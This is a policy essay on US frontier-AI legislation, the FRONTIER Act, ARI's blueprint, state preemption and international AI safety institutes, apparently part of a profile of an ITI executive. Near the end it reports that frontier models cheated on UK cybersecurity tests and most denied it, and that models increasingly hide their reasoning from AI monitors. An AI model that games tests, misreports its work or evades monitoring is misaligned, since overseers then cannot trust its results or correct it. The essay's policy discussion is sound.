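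These laws are similar, which weakens the argument about fifty sets of rules. The Fortune opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the states are more likely to create a "de-facto national standard" than a patchwork. That seems right for frontier safety, because a company that can report within 72 hours can also meet California's deadline. ITI's complaint is stronger for the many other state AI laws, which cover subjects ranging from advertisements to deepfakes and differ much more.

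Civil liberties and consumer groups object to giving up these protections in return for a federal promise. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* responded to the same White House request as ITI and urged the administration to withdraw it, saying deregulation endangered privacy and civil rights. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI. The group said the draft left out issues including discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud and harm to young people's mental health, Insurance Journal reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation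 bill*.

If Congress preempted only state rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, a job applicant could still rely on her state's discrimination law. The standard ITI requested in October 2025 was for AI in general and could preempt many more state laws. The critics' case is strongest against that request, because Congress would remove state protections in fields where it had not yet written its own.

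### Two proposals for binding rules

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents and publish information about new models. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body with access to their unredacted records at any time. Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

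The bill would probably have covered some of the agent incidents, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, which excludes deception within a designed evaluation. There could therefore be a dispute over which category applied to a breach that began in a test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a stricter plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August. A developer would still write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would decide whether it is good enough. The framework would have to cover five areas: weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that does AI research, and AI that acts outside human control. Government examiners would then check whether the company follows its framework and whether the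 framework meets the federal standard. ARI would never let a private body decide whether a framework meets that standard.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | ARI's blueprint, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heavier duties for larger companies | Those training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations that also spent $100 million or more on training in the past year |
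| Who checks them | Private auditors and, for the largest, a licensed private verifier | Government examiners, with accredited private verifiers possibly joining later |
| Emergency orders to halt a model | 45 days on a preliminary decision; 90 days, renewable, on a final one | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for longer |
| Stricter state laws | No new duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting | States may go beyond the federal minimum |

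ARI's plan also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their research AI had automated, and within four business days of a major change. Complying would not protect them from lawsuits, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The plan depends heavily on whether the government can hire enough experts. ARI concedes that the companies have the deepest technical knowledge and that federal staff probably could not examine them all continuously as the industry grows. Private verifiers would add capacity, but a verifier that depends on one developer for income has a reason to be lenient. ARI would limit the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any single developer and pass all fees through a fund the regulator controls. These safeguards are sensible, but they would make the system slower and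 more expensive than anything ITI has supported.

### Where ITI and ARI agree

The two groups have worked together before. In July 2024 they sent Congress a letter, joined by more than 45 organisations, companies and universities, asking it to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a basis in law. ARI's executive director announced the letter in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). Flynn's request for CAISI in 2026 continued that campaign, and ARI's plan would give CAISI a technical role. ARI also calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, much as Lang argued in 2023, but it would keep a compute threshold until something better exists.

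They also share a reason to want clear federal rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay another, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. CBS News reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Without the text, companies can't plan around the framework and the public can't judge whether it is any good. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own emergency orders.

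ITI and ARI disagree about who should judge a company's safety measures and whether a state may demand more. The House bill has moved towards ARI's position on state law. On 19 November, Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. Unless the bill passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

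ITI (2026) announced a federal safety framework for frontier AI on 7 December, offering the incoming Congress a "unified regulatory approach" on behalf of the technology industry. OpenAI and Google, both ITI members, had already published their own plans for federal legislation. By then, the leading House bill no longer included the broad preemption that ITI had sought in 2025.

A federal floor would still offer ITI's members some benefit. Under ARI's version, a company that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy any state requirement on the same conduct that was no stricter, so one federal examination could replace several similar state ones. The company would still have to meet stricter state requirements, such as Illinois's audits.

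## Her own articles on AI safety testing and international cooperation

The Atlantic Council published two articles by Lang, in July 2024 and July 2025, on how governments could develop a reliable way to test frontier models. Auditors and regulators need such tests to judge the models. She signed both articles as a fellow of the council's GeoTech Center. Neither byline mentions ITI, where she was a vice president throughout that period. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also has a contributor page that describes her as a fellow but lists no articles.

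The two articles are better evidence of Lang's own views than ITI's statements are, but they are not wholly separate from her job. They cover the same subjects, and she is unlikely to have published anything that ITI's members strongly opposed.

### The 2024 agreement to link safety institutes

In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul that established an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up their institutes since November 2023, when the first AI safety summit met at Bletchley Park in England.

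Lang welcomed the agreement in her 2024 article for the Atlantic Council, partly because people working on AI safety lacked shared terminology. They did not agree, for example, on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one, so two institutes could each promise to test every frontier model and end up testing different sets of models.

They also disagreed on what red-teaming means for AI. In cybersecurity, a red team is a group within an organisation that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. In AI, red teams often try to make a model do something it should refuse. Lang noted a further disagreement about whether evaluators also need other kinds of "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", or TEVV. In engineering, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use.

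There is a good case for the broader approach. Suppose a red team gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison once in 500 attempts. The team has shown that the safeguard can fail, but it doesn't know how often ordinary users would get the same answer or whether the instructions work. If the team had found nothing, it might have missed the flaw. A benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, lets evaluators compare models. A trial with volunteers can show whether a model helps people do something dangerous.

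Lang also wanted consistent metrics for risk, safety and performance. She hoped the institutes would share expertise, data and computing infrastructure, and perhaps develop training courses for practitioners. She gave them three priorities:

- Develop metrics for testing advanced models, including before release, and ways to put numbers on emerging risks.
- Take this work to international standards bodies, especially the AI subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so that more countries adopt it.
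- Work with companies, civil society and policymakers, and connect the outside groups that advise each institute.

The plan is sensible, though it suits ITI's members, who would have a place both in the standards bodies and among the outside groups. It also covers only how to test. Lang wrote that testing should help to "assess and manage" risks, but she did not say what should happen to a model that does badly.

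### The 2025 article on adoption

Lang returned to the subject a year later with Evi Fuelle, another fellow at the GeoTech Center. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) traced the change in AI politics to the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for "innovation and acceleration" and the US vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's statement. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

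Fuelle and Lang saw the same shift elsewhere. Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, Texas had removed the high-risk provisions from its own bill, and 44 European chief executives wanted to delay the EU's AI Act. They reported the industry's fear of a patchwork of state laws but did not endorse it. Three months later, ITI asked the White House for federal preemption.

Their account was fair for July 2025, but the statement that state proposals on AI risk had "stalled" was soon out of date, as California's law on frontier models was in force within six months. The German Marshall Fund paper *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted seven more states with bills similar to the California and New York laws. Its author also pointed out that the Trump administration had kept some of Biden's policies on high-risk uses within government.

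Fuelle and Lang made four recommendations to governments:

- Check whether existing regulation covers the new risks of AI agents, and consider flexible rules where it doesn't.
- Advance industry-led discussions of open-source and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), covering what developers need to share and when national security is at stake.
- Encourage companies to adopt internationally agreed tests, report results more consistently and improve the datasets that evaluators use.
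- Work with companies across borders, through forums such as the OECD, the United Nations and the network of institutes.

On testing, they warned against overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it fails on new data. They concluded that if adoption is the goal, then testing, evaluation and governance "are the methods".

This argument is persuasive when the buyer bears the risk, but less so when someone else does. A bank that can't tell how often a model misreads loan applications has good reason to hold back, and a trustworthy test would help it decide. But the same bank could be happy with a model that also helps criminals break into hospitals, because that danger doesn't affect its loans. Governments would still need a separate reason to test for that danger, and Lang had given one in 2024, when she treated safety as a goal in itself.

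In both articles, Lang wanted common tests, cooperation across borders and a large role for companies. The second had no separate recommendation on standards bodies, but it covered agents and open models, which the first did not. She wrote the first for the safety institutes and the second for national governments, many of which cared more about economic growth. The German Marshall Fund paper similarly advises Europeans who want to work with Washington to talk about cybersecurity or children's safety instead of "AI safety".

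### The campaign for the US institute

Between the two articles, ITI tried to secure the American institute's future. The Commerce Department had created it without a specific law, so a new administration could easily change it. ITI and ARI had written to congressional committee leaders in July 2024, the month of Lang's first article. On 21 October, ITI and ARI (2024) wrote to the leaders of both chambers, asking them to pass a law authorising the institute by the end of the year.

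ITI and ARI wanted the institute to concentrate on research and on testing models before release, with enough money for both. Committees had already approved a bill in each chamber, S. 4178 in the Senate and H.R. 9497 in the House. The two groups warned that without an institute, the United States would risk "letting other countries write the rules". More than 60 organisations signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as groups that often press for stricter regulation, such as Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

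The institute probably attracted such a broad coalition because it could not force anyone to do anything. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described the institute's work as "voluntary standards and testing" in ARI's release *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Jason Oxman spoke for ITI in the same release. Lang does not appear in the release or among the names on the letter, so her part in the campaign is unknown, although the request closely matches her article.

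Congress ended its session without passing either bill. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and focused its mission more on American innovation. A year later the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it.

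The centre's position had worsened by November 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent leader, its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters thought this arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared political interference with its findings.

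ITI and ARI were right to ask for a statute while both parties supported it. A statute could have fixed the centre's duties, and perhaps required it to publish, though it could not have guaranteed good leadership or a large budget. The centre still publishes some material. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice dated 24 November, it asked for comments on draft guidance until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Such guidance is close to what Lang asked for in 2024, but it can't replace published results on particular models.

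### What the network has produced

The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. Its members are nine countries and the EU. The United States remained a member, and NIST (2026) reported that CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting.

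The network's work since then matches Lang's first priority well. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, on automated evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes these as repeatable methods for scoring a model's answers without direct human judgement, often using another language model. Singapore, Japan and the UK had already led a joint exercise among members on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

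The Canadian government addressed the problem of inconsistent reporting that Fuelle and Lang had raised. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advised evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand and trust a result. The network has also consulted industry leaders and civil society groups, who joined its meeting in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

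Progress on formal standards has been slower. In December 2025, ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union issued a joint statement committing them to consider human rights and the social side of AI when they write standards (ANSI, *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards*, 2025). The statement doesn't include a test that a laboratory could run. In October 2026 the UK institute still hoped that its work on best practice "could later inform formal technical standards" (UK AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

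UK AISI acknowledged after the San Diego meeting that evaluators also haven't settled how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models. This matters for the division of duties that Lang proposed to Congress in 2023, because a company that builds a model into a security product has to assess the product, and good tests of the model alone may not be enough.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 did less for a "globally coordinated approach" than Fuelle and Lang had hoped. Governments of 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The number of endorsers later passed 90, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts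 declaration*. Leading AI companies separately made two voluntary commitments, Fortune (2026) reported. The American signature was an advance on the Paris summit, but it may have been easy to obtain because the declaration required little.

### Models that are harder to measure and monitor

Lang wrote in 2024 that evaluators struggled to measure emerging risks consistently. The problem has since become harder because models are improving quickly.

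METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also attempted. A model's "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate they would grow 64-fold in two years, the time between Lang's first article and the network's first guidance document. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, so paying skilled people to attempt them for comparison costs more.

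The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement, which is also harder to score. Newsroom America reported that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Evaluators therefore can't yet leave test design to models.

Even a clear score can mislead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. A common metric does not prevent misleading scores if every institute uses a test with the same loophole.

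Companies can also limit what outsiders learn. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which is plausible, was that the information could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, but readers could not check most of the reasoning.

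Monitoring is the usual fallback when tests before release are imperfect. A second AI model reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to prevent harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make this possible in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) and found many of them weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to review.

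These findings make Lang's call for better measurement more urgent. They also make it risky to postpone other safeguards until the metrics are ready, because models may keep advancing faster than the metrics.

### Who may stop a release

Better metrics would not settle who has authority over a model's release. If every institute in the network tested a new model and agreed that it could help an amateur shut down a power station, the developer could still disagree about how serious the danger was and want to release the model anyway. The institutes would have no way to act on their findings.

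The British institute is in roughly this position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In the United States, Trump asked companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the Associated Press reported that his administration had not explained how it would check on them.

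In 2025, Lang and Fuelle asked governments to look for gaps in their rules on AI agents and fill them with flexible frameworks. They also wanted each company and policymaker to understand its responsibilities. A government could follow this advice by giving a regulator the power to delay a model's release, but Lang and Fuelle did not propose this or any other way to settle a dispute over a dangerous model.

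Lang could reply that measurement has to come first, since a power to block models without agreed tests would invite arbitrary decisions. This argument has some support. When the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of some Anthropic models in June 2026, outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether it was right. But the episode also showed that governments will not always wait for the metrics. While the science is still developing, Congress can set out who may intervene, for how long and on what evidence, as the FRONTIER Act would do through its emergency orders.
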